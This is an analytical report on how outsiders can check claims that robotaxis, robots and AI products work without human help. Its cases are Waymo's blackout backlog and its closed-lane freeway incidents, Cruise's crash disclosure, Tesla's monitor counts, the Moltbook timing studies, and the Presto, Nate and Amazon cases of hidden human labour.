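Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, which would need no human help. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many Waymos stood still in the streets.

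Waymo gave its account three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that they are making the safest choice. The blackout caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests, which led to a backlog, and the slow replies added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

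A backlog like this can form quickly. Suppose ten assistants can each answer two requests a minute. At 15 requests a minute, hardly any cars wait. At 25 a minute, the queue grows by five cars a minute, and after an hour a new request has 300 others ahead of it and waits 15 minutes. A fleet that seems to need almost no human help on an ordinary day can therefore come to a halt when many cars need the same minor help at once.

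Waymo's figures suggest that the timing of the requests mattered more than the total. If each of the 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second answer, answering them all would have taken about 58 hours, or 50 minutes each for 70 assistants, the number Waymo had on duty two months later. So the requests probably arrived close together, took much longer than 30 seconds, or went to far fewer people. Cars that never got across may also have sent many more requests.

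San Francisco's supervisors later questioned Waymo at a hearing. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, at least three Waymo cars had directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the electricity company that started the trouble. Waymo apologised and said the surge in requests had also slowed its answers on the hotline for first responders. A fire crew that needed a car moved may have been waiting for the same staff as the cars. California's 30-second limit for answering calls from first responders took effect the following July.

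Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That diagnosis counts against the claim of full autonomy, because if the cars did what their designers intended and the service still failed, the service depended on the people answering the cars' requests for help. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University said the outage showed the need to regulate how companies use remote staff.

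More assistants might not have been enough. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that in photographs of the jams, some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if assistants answer each car's question separately.

The outage also qualifies Waymo's February statement to Markey that a car has usually solved its problem before the answer arrives. That may be true on average, but slow replies can add to congestion only if some cars stand still while waiting for them.

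Waymo says it introduced the confirmations out of caution in its early days, and that it is now giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively". If so, the cars' dependence on human confirmation was partly company policy rather than a fixed technical limit. The change should reduce requests, but outsiders can't tell whether the cars have become better at assessing dark junctions or just request confirmation less often.

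Waymo published the number of crossings but not the number of confirmations. With both, anyone could have calculated an intervention rate for dark signals. Waymo's account also did not say how many cars stalled or how long the slowest answer took.

### Cruise's collision and what it told regulators

Cruise, like Waymo, could charge for driverless rides in San Francisco from August 2023. On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her too. The robotaxi braked to a stop, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

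When Cruise recalled the software that November, it said the system had mistaken the collision for a side impact and had pulled over to get out of traffic. Cruise attributed the movement to the software, not a remote worker. The car was thus carrying out its own fallback, as a Level 4 system should be able to do, when it hurt her further. Almost anyone who could see the scene would have told it to stay where it was.

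In a later collision, a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica and stopped in its lane. The NTSB reports that a remote assistant called 911 and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb. The student had only minor injuries. The Waymo relied on a person at a point when the Cruise had acted alone, and Waymo's arrangement was probably safer.

Cruise lost its permits partly because of what it left out when it described the collision. Its first public statement mentioned hard braking but not the dragging. The next day, Cruise staff met DMV officials and played them video from the car. The DMV later said it had seen footage only up to the first stop, and had learned of the second movement from another government agency. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video.

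Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that both versions were partly right. Cruise's staff had tried to play the full video, but a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing the end, and nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed. More than 100 Cruise employees already knew about the dragging.

On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, partly on the ground that the company had misrepresented safety information. Such misrepresentation remains a ground for immediate suspension under the 2026 rules. Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country two days later. In 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, and that December General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business. Nusca (2026), in *What California regulators want from Waymo*,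 cites the case as an example of how fast a safety incident can derail a company in this industry.

The company had the only complete recording, and the DMV learned about the withheld footage because another agency mentioned it. Otherwise, officials might have gone on believing that the car had hit the woman and stopped. An auditor of autonomy claims faces the same difficulty, although this footage concerned what the car did rather than whether a human had been helping it.

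Even the full video can't show whether a remote assistant would have understood the situation in time if the car had waited for one. A single collision also doesn't show how many other crashes Cruise's software had misclassified when no one was under the car.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. Roadworks often close freeway lanes, so claiming that the cars can drive there autonomously implies that they can recognise closures and stay out of them. During 2026 Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so, and each time the company or the state restricted where they could drive.

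| 2026 | What happened | Effect on driverless freeway driving |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into closed work zones in Phoenix, past ramp closure signs | Waymo restricts it for a time |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricts it again |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates its software | It starts to resume on 25 June |
| 1 October – 9 November | Eleven more closed-lane incidents | None at first |
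| 11 November | The California DMV changes Waymo's permit | Banned in California |
| By 17 November | Waymo pauses its freeway rides elsewhere | None in any market |

The spring entries come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the autumn ones come from later recall papers, which Rivers (2026) describes in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Nusca writes that freeway rides resumed gradually from late July, a month later than the date in the table. Perhaps the cars first returned without passengers.

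Two events in early November led to the ban. Three Waymos entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates the Burlingame entries to 5 November, while the recall papers list three on 9 November that may be the same ones. The DMV told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the "recurring incursions" were an imminent hazard to public safety and had continued despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents.

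Waymo's June filing doesn't mention remote staff having any part in these entries. Waymo attributes them to the driving system giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. A car that doesn't recognise a closure has no reason to request help with it, so in at least some of these cases human help was probably missing because nobody had requested it. This is the danger Koopman described, in which a car doesn't detect its own confusion. Such a trip would look fully autonomous in a count of remote assistance requests.

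Besides the software changes in its remedy, Waymo told NHTSA that it had made operational changes to "enable more Remote Assistance capability" when a car enters a freeway construction zone. It didn't specify what staff could now do or how they would know a car had entered a zone. The phrase is good evidence that Waymo wanted people to help get its cars out of these zones, but not that anyone had been helping before.

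Waymo called the November episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter, and said that nobody was hurt at Burlingame. The recall papers list 24 entries between April and November. Outsiders can't calculate a failure rate from them, because Waymo hasn't published how many closures its cars met and avoided. But the entries were clustered, with five on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day in the Bay Area. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same cones, so "isolated" is a poor description. The clusters also suggest that whoever was supervising the fleet did not or could not warn the later cars in time.

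On 20 November Waymo announced two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for cars that failed to obey people directing traffic by hand, as Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported. Each appears to cover the whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Rivers writes that Waymo had solved one problem before filing the papers but was still working on the other. At the end of November, Waymo was addressing the closed-lane problem by keeping the cars off freeways.

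Waymo had used the same kind of remedy that spring, after its cars drove into standing water on faster roads. According to NHTSA, it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps as an interim measure. This is a sensible way to protect people, and it narrows the operational design domain to conditions the cars can handle, so they can still count as Level 4 without having learned to handle standing water.

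An autonomy claim hides such a change if it doesn't state the conditions it applies to. Waymo offered a freeway service on 1 November and had withdrawn it by 17 November. The claim "our cars drive themselves on the freeway" would have needed correcting, but "our cars drive themselves" could have stayed on a website throughout. To resume the service on California's freeways, Waymo has to convince the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The agency has set no date, and Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

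## Observation from outside and public demonstrations

Riders, reporters and hobbyists can't demand a company's records as accident investigators can, but they can look inside a car, read its number plate and compare notes. This works fairly well for checking whether someone is in the vehicle, but badly for detecting anyone operating or assisting it remotely.

### Tesla takes the monitors out of its cars

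On 22 January 2026, Elon Musk announced on X that Tesla had started robotaxi drives in Austin "with no safety monitor in the car". Transport Topics (2026) reported that Tesla's shares rose by as much as 4 percent after the post. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI software, wrote more precisely that Tesla was starting with "a few unsupervised vehicles" mixed into a fleet that still had monitors.

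The same day, a Tesla enthusiast posted a video of two of these robotaxis, each with a black Tesla close behind. Electrek concluded that Tesla had moved the safety monitors into chase cars. The Drive (2026) points out that Musk's post was literally true, because the monitors were no longer in the robotaxis. The video doesn't show whether the people in the black Teslas could intervene. To do so, they would have needed a way to stop or steer a robotaxi from a separate car.

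Another enthusiast, David Moss, had taken 54 rides by 28 January in search of an unmonitored car without finding one, according to Gizmodo (2026). Electrek reported that a volunteer tracker had found only 32 cars in Tesla's network at about that time. If two of the 32 had been running without monitors and picking up riders at random, Moss would have had about a 97 percent chance of getting one. So Tesla was probably running fewer than two unmonitored cars, or choosing who rode in them. Gizmodo suspected the latter, since the known passengers were prominent Tesla fans.

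### How Robotaxi Tracker counts cars

The volunteer tracker is Robotaxi Tracker, a website that Ethan McKanna, an engineering student at Texas A&M, built after reverse-engineering Tesla's app. Robotaxi Tracker's *Methodology* describes its three main sources of data:

- **Sightings.** Someone who spots a robotaxi submits its number plate and a photo, and an administrator checks them before adding the car.
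- **Rides.** Passengers log the plate, the distance and a screenshot. The site's iPhone app can also log rides automatically.
- **Waiting times.** Software repeatedly checks how long Tesla's app says a rider would wait at fixed points around the city. If the app promises a car within three minutes at two points half an hour apart, at least two cars must be running.

The waiting times don't depend on anyone photographing a car, but they can't show whether there is a monitor inside, which only someone who sees into the car can tell. The site's methodology, which McKanna last updated in April 2026, doesn't include the presence of a monitor among the details recorded for each car and ride. The site's "supervised" label seems to be attached to the number plate and based on riders' reports, so it goes out of date when Tesla removes the monitor from that car. The Next Web's *Tesla's Austin robotaxis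 are now fully driverless, tracking shows* reports that in August McKanna found cars giving unsupervised rides although the site had marked their plates as supervised.

News reports have quoted different counts from the site. CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Unsupervised Robotaxi Count IS Growing* (2026) gave the number of unmonitored cars in May. *Unsupervised Tesla Robotaxis numbers in Texas spike ahead of the Cybercab launch* (Ro, 2026) gave a much higher number in August. *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles* (Lambert, 2026) covered the Austin cars into September.

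| 2026 | Cars | What the number counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 32 | All cars found in the network so far | Electrek |
| May | 27 of 48 | Austin cars without a monitor, out of all those carrying riders | CleanTechnica |
| Mid-August | 28 | Active unmonitored cars in six markets | The Next Web |
| About a week later | 54 | Austin cars on 170 logged rides, all without a monitor | The Next Web |
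| 23 August | Over 150 | Unmonitored cars in the Texas region | Ro |
| Early September | Over 100 | Austin cars that observers saw carrying riders | Lambert |
| 22 September | 8 | The same, over the previous seven days | Lambert |

The best-supported finding is that Austin stopped using monitors around the start of August 2026. None of the 170 rides the site logged there over two weeks had a monitor. If those rides were a random sample, the true share of monitored rides was probably below 2 percent. They weren't random, because people who install a robotaxi tracking app tend to be enthusiasts, and Tesla seems to have given enthusiasts its first unmonitored rides in January. McKanna also had a conflict of interest, since he spent that summer as an intern on Tesla's robotaxi team. But other riders, whose posts don't depend on him, reported the same change on Reddit and X.

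The size of the fleet is much less certain. The site's count of unmonitored cars rose from 28 to over 150 in less than two weeks, partly because McKanna changed its data sources and found cars it had been missing. Missed cars may also partly explain why several outlets reported earlier in the summer that the fleet was shrinking.

Repeat sightings provide another estimate of the fleet's size. The 170 rides were in only 54 different cars, which would suggest a fleet of about 57 if each ride had been equally likely to be in any car. But Engadget's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026) includes a post from an observer who had already counted 94 plates on unmonitored cars in Austin by 18 August. Either many of those cars had stopped carrying riders, or the people logging rides lived in the same few neighbourhoods and kept getting the same cars.

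A count of cars that people saw carrying passengers would fall when the observers went home, even if every car kept running. Lambert treats the September drop to eight cars as a collapse of the fleet, but he also writes that Tesla had invited supporters to Austin for a launch on 3 September, and that ride videos dried up once they left. He contrasts the eight with the 476 cars Tesla had registered, but the registrations cover all of Texas, and Tesla also operates in Dallas and Houston. Observers had seen 179 of the registered cars in the previous 30 days, which is probably a better minimum for the Texas fleet, although some may have been test cars.

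### A million unsupervised miles

Tesla publishes mileage totals but no fleet numbers. It reported 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles on 22 July and one million on 3 September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). It gave no breakdown by city and no detailed disengagement data (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*).

The tracker's mileage estimate is no check on these totals, because its model takes Tesla's official figures as fixed points and only spreads the miles over the days between them. The tracker's car counts are more useful. Tesla's total rose by 620,000 miles in 43 days, or about 14,400 a day. Waymo's cars averaged roughly 190 miles a day each in early 2026, and at that rate Tesla would have needed about 76 cars. The tracker showed only 28 in mid-August, and each would have had to drive more than 500 miles a day, which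 is hardly possible in a city with stops for charging. Tesla's total is therefore plausible only if the tracker was missing most of the cars, as McKanna's revision suggests, or if Tesla also counted test miles without passengers.

It is also unclear what Tesla means by "unsupervised". Dow takes it to mean that no human anywhere is driving the car, although he writes that Tesla allows occasional remote control. James takes it to mean that there is no monitor in the vehicle. A mile driven with a chase car behind the robotaxi could count as unsupervised under James's definition, and so could a few hundred feet driven by a remote driver.

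By 2 December Tesla had changed its wording and announced more than 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether that total included miles with a monitor aboard. If it did not, Tesla drove nine million unmonitored miles in 90 days, which would take about 525 cars at Waymo's mileage per car. This is possible, since the tracker listed over 1,300 Tesla robotaxis by then. But subtracting the earlier total from the new one is unreliable until Tesla explains whether the two words mean the same thing.

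Elluswamy added in July that the unsupervised cars had had "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Dow objects that government documents record at least 17. Those appear to be the 17 crashes whose reports Tesla refiled in May, and a safety monitor was aboard in every crash, so they don't contradict a claim about unsupervised miles. The Houston crash involving a remote operator may be a better counterexample, but Tesla has never said what makes an incident notable.

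### What an empty seat can't show

Riders and passers-by can see that the front seats are empty, but not whether one of Tesla's remote drivers is in control.

In August a passenger in Austin filmed a robotaxi that could not find its way past a kerb extension lined with plastic posts. It edged towards them twice, backing up in between, and finally went straight through them. The Next Web notes that nobody outside Tesla knows whether a remote operator approved the manoeuvre. One would expect such slow, hesitant driving from a remote driver with a 10 mph limit, but also from software that could not handle the obstacle.

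Having many videos of a system doesn't necessarily show how much it relies on human operators. Understanding AI's *What I learned watching 78 videos from Tesla's Austin robotaxis* covers the first two weeks of the service in 2025. The reporter found reason to believe that Tesla had remote operators but could not tell how the arrangement worked or how often the operators took control.

A chase car is easier to detect because anyone on the street can film it. But a passenger's ride log wouldn't record it, so the tracker could count a closely followed car as unsupervised. Dow writes that Tesla has since stopped using chase cars.

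A car's hardware can be better evidence of autonomy than an empty driver's seat. Fortune (2026) reported that on 3 September Tesla sent dozens of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, onto the streets of Austin. Nobody inside can take the wheel, whatever the company's staffing policy. A remote driver doesn't need controls in the car, however, so Engadget goes too far in writing that such a car "couldn't have human supervision".

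### Demonstrations

Outsiders observing a ride-hailing service can at least choose when and where to look, whereas the company usually makes those choices for a demonstration. A successful demonstration proves that the system did something at least once, possibly with help. It doesn't show how many attempts the company made, whether anyone controlled the system remotely, or how extensively staff prepared the route or room.

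The number of attempts behind a demonstration video matters a great deal, because a video of one perfect run looks the same whether the car succeeds every time or only rarely. If a car completes a route without help in only one of 20 tries on average, a crew that films 20 attempts has a 64 percent chance of recording at least one perfect run.

In October 2016, Tesla released a video of a Model X driving through the Palo Alto area and parking itself. The video opened with the caption "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons." In a deposition that Reuters reported in January 2023, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified that Tesla had mapped the route in advance, that drivers had taken over during practice runs, and that a car had hit a fence while trying to park itself with no driver. He said the video was meant to show what was possible to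 build, not what customers could buy.

The caption may have been accurate about the run on screen, but the unseen runs would have changed a viewer's mind. Tesla's disengagement report to California for 2016 gave the public an early hint of them. It recorded 182 disengagements over 550 autonomous miles in October and November, or about one every three miles. California's old disengagement reports had many faults, but the public could learn more about the car from this one than from the video. Tesla was legally required to provide both the report and the testimony, and the testimony came nearly six years after the video.

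Tesla's humanoid Optimus robots poured drinks and chatted with guests at a company event near Los Angeles in October 2024. Musk had told the crowd that the robots would walk among them, but the presentation did not explain that people were helping to operate them. Some guests found out by asking, and one operator told a guest through the robot's speaker that a human was assisting. Bloomberg reported a few days later that the robots had used AI to walk, while staff controlled some of their other abilities remotely. Many guests were most impressed by the conversation, which people largely supplied.

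The robot company 1X was more open when it began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 home robot, in October 2025. It told customers before they paid that an employee could operate the robot remotely for chores it had not learned. Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried NEO and reported that a human controlled everything she saw it do. Customers therefore knew about the human role, as they did with Prosper's Alfie, but not what share of the housework the robot could do alone.

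### Posting times on Moltbook

Observers cannot see whether a person is directing a software agent, so researchers have tried to infer human involvement from timing. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. It soon drew worldwide attention for posts in which agents discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion and declared hostility to humanity. Many readers assumed the agents had come up with these ideas on their own.

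Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tested that assumption using the schedule built into OpenClaw, the software that runs the agents. OpenClaw wakes each agent periodically, by default every four hours or more on Moltbook, to read the site and decide whether to post. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly regular intervals, while an owner who tells it to post right away disrupts that pattern.

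Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. An account that posts after gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores about 0.2. One with gaps of 6 minutes, 12 minutes, 12 hours and 3.7 hours has the same average but scores above 1. Li treated scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as human-influenced.

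The data covered 226,938 posts over two weeks, but only 9,838 of the 55,932 accounts had posted at least five times, the minimum for a score. Of the scored accounts, 15.3 percent counted as autonomous, 54.8 percent as human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. Li also looked for the first account to post on each of six viral themes. Three of these accounts had irregular timing, and none of the six was clearly regular. Li attributes a fourth theme, hostility to humanity, to people, mainly because it almost disappeared after the site shut down and restarted, though the first account to post about it had an intermediate score of 0.88.

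Li did not know the true status of any account, so the method depends on that shutdown for confirmation. The site went offline after a security breach, and owners had to reconnect their agents afterwards. Li reports that irregular accounts returned first, making up 87.7 percent of those posting in the first six hours. Li contradicts this elsewhere, explaining a surge of regular accounts in the days after the restart by saying that they needed no reconnection and came back before the humans did. Li also says the outage lasted 44 hours, but the stated start and end times are 68 hours apart. These inconsistencies make the shutdown weak support for the method.

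Other researchers have used the same statistic to reach the opposite conclusion. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined 100 of Moltbook's busiest agents and found that 99 had irregular timing, with typical gaps of under four minutes between actions. It concludes that they were automated, because no human keeps up that pace. The two studies are not directly comparable, since Li left out comments, but irregular timing alone can't identify a human.

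Posting speed is more informative. *Autoreflection* (2026) analysed a prominent account, eudaemon_0, which made 6,224 comments in 11 days. Almost half came less than five seconds after the previous one, and some pairs of comments over 500 characters long arrived milliseconds apart. Nobody was typing those comments by hand as they appeared, but a person could still have told the agent what to write about or started each burst.

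Technical problems can also make an independent agent look irregular. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reports that its Moltbook agents ran on a 20-minute schedule, but some sessions needed manual restarts after hitting server or usage limits. Those restarts served only to keep the schedule going. Conversely, an agent following human-written instructions can look independent if its owner schedules them at perfectly regular times.

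Even a perfect timing test would show only what triggered a post. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An agent that posts about its consciousness every four hours without prompting may be following an instruction its owner wrote a week earlier.

Li recounts that researchers at the security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone and learned from it that about 17,000 human accounts were behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, or about 88 agents per account. Timing could not have revealed this. The news site 404 Media found that the same flaw let people post as any agent, so the account name on a post from before the shutdown is poor evidence that an AI wrote it.

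## Cases of hidden human labour

The number of people behind Moltbook's agents was recorded in the site's database and could not have been counted from posting times. Internal records can also show how many people are behind a commercial product. When American securities regulators and prosecutors suspect that a company has misled investors, they can demand its records, including messages between executives. They did so with Presto Automation, which sold a drive-through ordering system, and Nate, which made a shopping app. Both had told investors that their products worked with little or no human help.

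### Who took the orders at Presto's restaurants

Presto mainly sold tablets for paying at restaurant tables until it moved into AI with Presto Voice, which took spoken orders at drive-throughs. It went public in September 2022 by merging with a listed shell company, which raised about $55.5 million from investors for the deal. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later examined what Presto had told investors and published its findings as *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025).

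In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto claimed that Presto Voice eliminated "human order taking". It also told investors that the system had "automated order completion" rates of 95 to 99 percent at its largest customer, and "non-intervention" rates above 95 percent.

Presto began installing the first version built on its own technology in September 2022. An order went through four steps:

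1. The customer spoke, and speech recognition software turned the words into text.
2. The text appeared on the screen of a worker elsewhere, often in the Philippines or India.
3. The worker entered the order into the restaurant's system.
4. Software turned the confirmation into speech and played it to the customer.

A drive-through customer using Presto's system would have heard only a synthetic voice repeating the order correctly. The software handled parts of the conversation, but it could not complete an order without a human worker. Presto began testing a more advanced version in June 2023, and workers still had to enter about 70 percent of the orders at the restaurants that tried it.

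### How the same orders can give 95 percent and zero

Presto's rates counted an intervention only when a member of the restaurant's own staff took over an order. The workers abroad did not count.

Suppose an AI system handles 1,000 orders at a restaurant, and the restaurant's staff step in on 50 of them. The share of orders completed "without intervention" then depends on whose work counts as an intervention.

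| What counts as an intervention | First in-house version | Version tested from June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant staff take over | 95% | 95% |
| Restaurant staff take over, or an off-site worker enters the order | 0% | 25–30% |
| Either of those, or an off-site worker supervises | 0% | 0% |

The middle row has a range because the orders that restaurant staff took over may overlap with those that off-site workers entered. The bottom row follows from Presto Automation's *Form 8-K* (2023), in which the company explained that people supervised the newer system, ready to correct it immediately, even when it completed an order by itself.

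Presto's 95 percent figure could be an accurate intervention rate for one human role, and a useful one for a restaurant owner who wants to free staff from the drive-through window. An investor also needed to know about the other workers, because Presto had to pay them and would need more as it added restaurants.

By the end of 2023, the figure overstated the system's average performance, even by its own narrow definition. Presto disclosed that December that the non-intervention rate averaged 85 percent across restaurants using its technology, and that only some restaurants reached 95 percent.

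The zeros in the table apply only to Presto's own technology. The rates of 95 to 99 percent came from Checkers, a burger chain whose Presto Voice units ran on technology from another company, Hi Auto. Presto's executives understood that human workers supported Hi Auto's system "to some extent", but the SEC gives no figure for how often. The SEC faulted Presto for presenting the technology as its own and for passing on Hi Auto's numbers without disclosing their source or that it had not verified them. The case therefore does not prove that people entered every order at every restaurant.

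### What the executives wrote to each other

In January 2022, eight months before Presto installed its own system anywhere, one executive told another that accuracy was not a major concern with "humans in the loop" (HITL), the industry's term for such workers. The next day the same executive added that Presto would switch to its own technology only "when we've nailed the HITL". Presto therefore planned to use human labour from the start, rather than adding it after the software performed poorly.

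In October 2022, a senior Presto executive warned colleagues not to mention an "automation rate" to customers "because it infers no supervision which isn't true". They then discussed whether "automated completion rate", "intervention rate" or another term would be better. In January 2023, another executive objected that Presto was advertising accuracy above 95 percent to investors "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work". This was slightly overstated, since the software did the listening, but people processed the orders. An investor presentation Presto filed that month still used both disputed terms.

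The messages show that people at Presto knew the rate could mislead. Testing at a drive-through might have shown that the rate was misleading, but could not have revealed what they knew. Outsiders had little chance of working out the problem. An analyst who covered Presto's shares had understood the rates to include any human intervention, and learned only from a November 2023 filing how many orders people were handling.

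The SEC also found that Presto had no established process for reviewing its regular filings, so nobody was formally responsible for their accuracy. This may help explain why the company kept publishing a number that several executives objected to.

### Three corrections and no fine

Presto began to correct its account after it learned that the SEC was investigating. On 11 October 2023 it disclosed that off-site workers helped to "enter, review, validate and correct" orders. On 17 November it added that more than 70 percent of orders needed this help. On 14 December it explained that this figure came only from the few restaurants testing the newer version, and that workers entered every order at the other restaurants using Presto's technology. The November correction was itself misleading because it did not say that the rate applied only to the test restaurants.

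Presto settled in January 2025 without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no court has tested them. But Presto had already disclosed the central fact in its December 2023 filing, where it wrote that the restaurants outside the test used human workers "in all instances".

The SEC ordered Presto to cease and desist from violating the relevant securities laws. In its summary of the case, the SEC (2025) says it imposed no civil penalty because Presto cooperated and tried to put things right. According to the order, the SEC also considered the company's financial condition, which was poor. Nasdaq had suspended trading in its shares the previous August. The order applied only to the company, not to any executive.

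In 2023, while it was correcting its filings, Presto Automation told investors that its human agents would "always play a role" in ensuring accuracy and called them a significant competitive advantage. By the following year, it was testing a version that it described as autonomous, with no off-site workers. Restaurant Dive asked how it had improved the technology so much and got no reply. The new claim may have been true, but Presto had given outsiders no better way to check it than they had for the old one.

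### Nate's "93% to 97%"

Nate's app let shoppers buy from any online shop with one tap. The app was supposed to choose the size, fill in the billing and shipping details, and confirm the purchase. Albert Saniger founded the company in 2018 and raised more than $40 million for it. He now faces criminal charges and a civil suit from the SEC. The claims below about his conduct and Nate's operations are allegations that no court has ruled on.

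In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre secretly completed the Nate app's purchases by hand, and that its true automation rate was "effectively zero percent". It also alleges that Saniger told employees to keep the rate secret, restricted access to the internal dashboard that displayed it, and falsely called the data a trade secret. Waymo also calls its rate of remote help a trade secret. The Nate allegations show why an investor or regulator shouldn't accept that explanation without seeing the number in confidence, though they are not evidence against Waymo.

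The SEC's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that an employee of a venture capital fund asked how often Nate's system currently failed and a person had to step in. On 28 February 2020, Saniger replied that "success ranges from 93% to 97%", and that it was above 99 percent for Nate's target customers and the websites they used most. The SEC alleges that people were manually completing virtually all orders at the time. The fund invested $4 million five weeks later.

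Saniger's reply contained some warnings. The investor had asked how often people were involved, and he answered with a rate of "success". He limited it to "the automation piece only" and assumed a user base that represented the whole world, which Nate did not have, so the rate did not measure what happened to real orders. His lawyers might argue that he was describing how well the automation would work when it ran, not how often it ran. The SEC contends that the reply implied most purchases needed no human, which is how most readers would understand it.

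One of the fund's employees also tested the app by buying something from an online shop, and the purchase appeared to work. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave staff a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could complete their later orders promptly. If so, a successful test purchase did not show whether Nate's software or its workers had completed the order. A series of anonymous purchases might have revealed more, because manual processing took much longer than the ten-second average that Saniger had allegedly claimed to another investor.

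On 11 June 2021, as Nate was finishing a funding round of about $34 million, an employee who worked on automation confirmed to Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero", according to an internal message quoted by the SEC.

By that autumn, the SEC says, Nate was completing a significant portion of its orders without manual work, using bots, simpler programs that could handle only websites they had been specifically trained on. The SEC still treats Saniger's claims as false because he had promised investors something more advanced. That objection concerns the kind of technology rather than its autonomy, since a simple bot that completes a purchase alone is more autonomous than a sophisticated neural network that needs a person to press the button.

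In June 2022 the news outlet The Information published an article that cast doubt on Nate's use of AI. Nate then failed to complete its next funding round and closed in January 2023. MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reports that Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025 and that the court released him on a $250,000 bond that lets him live in Spain. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), the criminal case is the first about AI disclosures to head towards trial instead of a settlement, and it was still at an early stage in June 2026. Pretrial motions were due in September and a status conference was set for 5 November, so a verdict before 2027 would be surprising.

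### Labelling, checking and doing the job

After the 2022 article, Saniger allegedly said that Nate used people only for payment risks, data labelling, training, and completing purchases in certain "edge cases". Prosecutors say this was false, but a similar statement would be true at many companies. Most AI products rely on human labour somewhere, so finding it doesn't by itself disprove a claim of autonomy.

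A useful test is to ask what would happen if all the workers suddenly stopped. If they only label old data to train the system, customers would notice no immediate change, although the system might stop improving. If they decide the cases that the software can't, some customers would get a wrong result or none. If they do the task itself, as they did at most of Presto's restaurants, the service would stop.

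Amazon's Just Walk Out stores are the best-known case of people confusing these kinds of work. Cameras and sensors record what shoppers take from the shelves, and Amazon charges them after they leave, without a checkout. In May 2023, The Information reported that Amazon had more than 1,000 people in India working on the system in mid-2022. Their jobs included labelling video to train it and double-checking some transactions. The story drew little notice until April 2024, when Amazon was removing the system from its larger grocery shops. It then went viral as the cruder claim that workers in India were watching shoppers over video and acting as remote cashiers. The Information used the episode as an example of how online media distort a story.

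Amazon denied the viral claims about Just Walk Out, saying that its staff "don't watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts" and that its software generates them automatically, according to *Amazon denies 'Just Walk Out' tech relies on humans watching on CCTV*. An Amazon spokesperson said that staff examined only "a small minority" of visits, when the technology could not determine what a shopper had taken, Entrepreneur reported. In Axios' *Amazon pushes back on perception of Just Walk Out* (2024), an executive said that a team of "way less than 1,000" people did the reviews "after the fact".

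Amazon's defence that workers reviewed visits "after the fact" is weaker than it sounds. Shoppers receive the bill by email after leaving the store, so a worker could review a visit after it ended and still decide what the customer paid. When that happened, a person did part of the cashier's job. Amazon's denial does rule out a hidden cashier watching every shopper, and nothing in the original report contradicts that.

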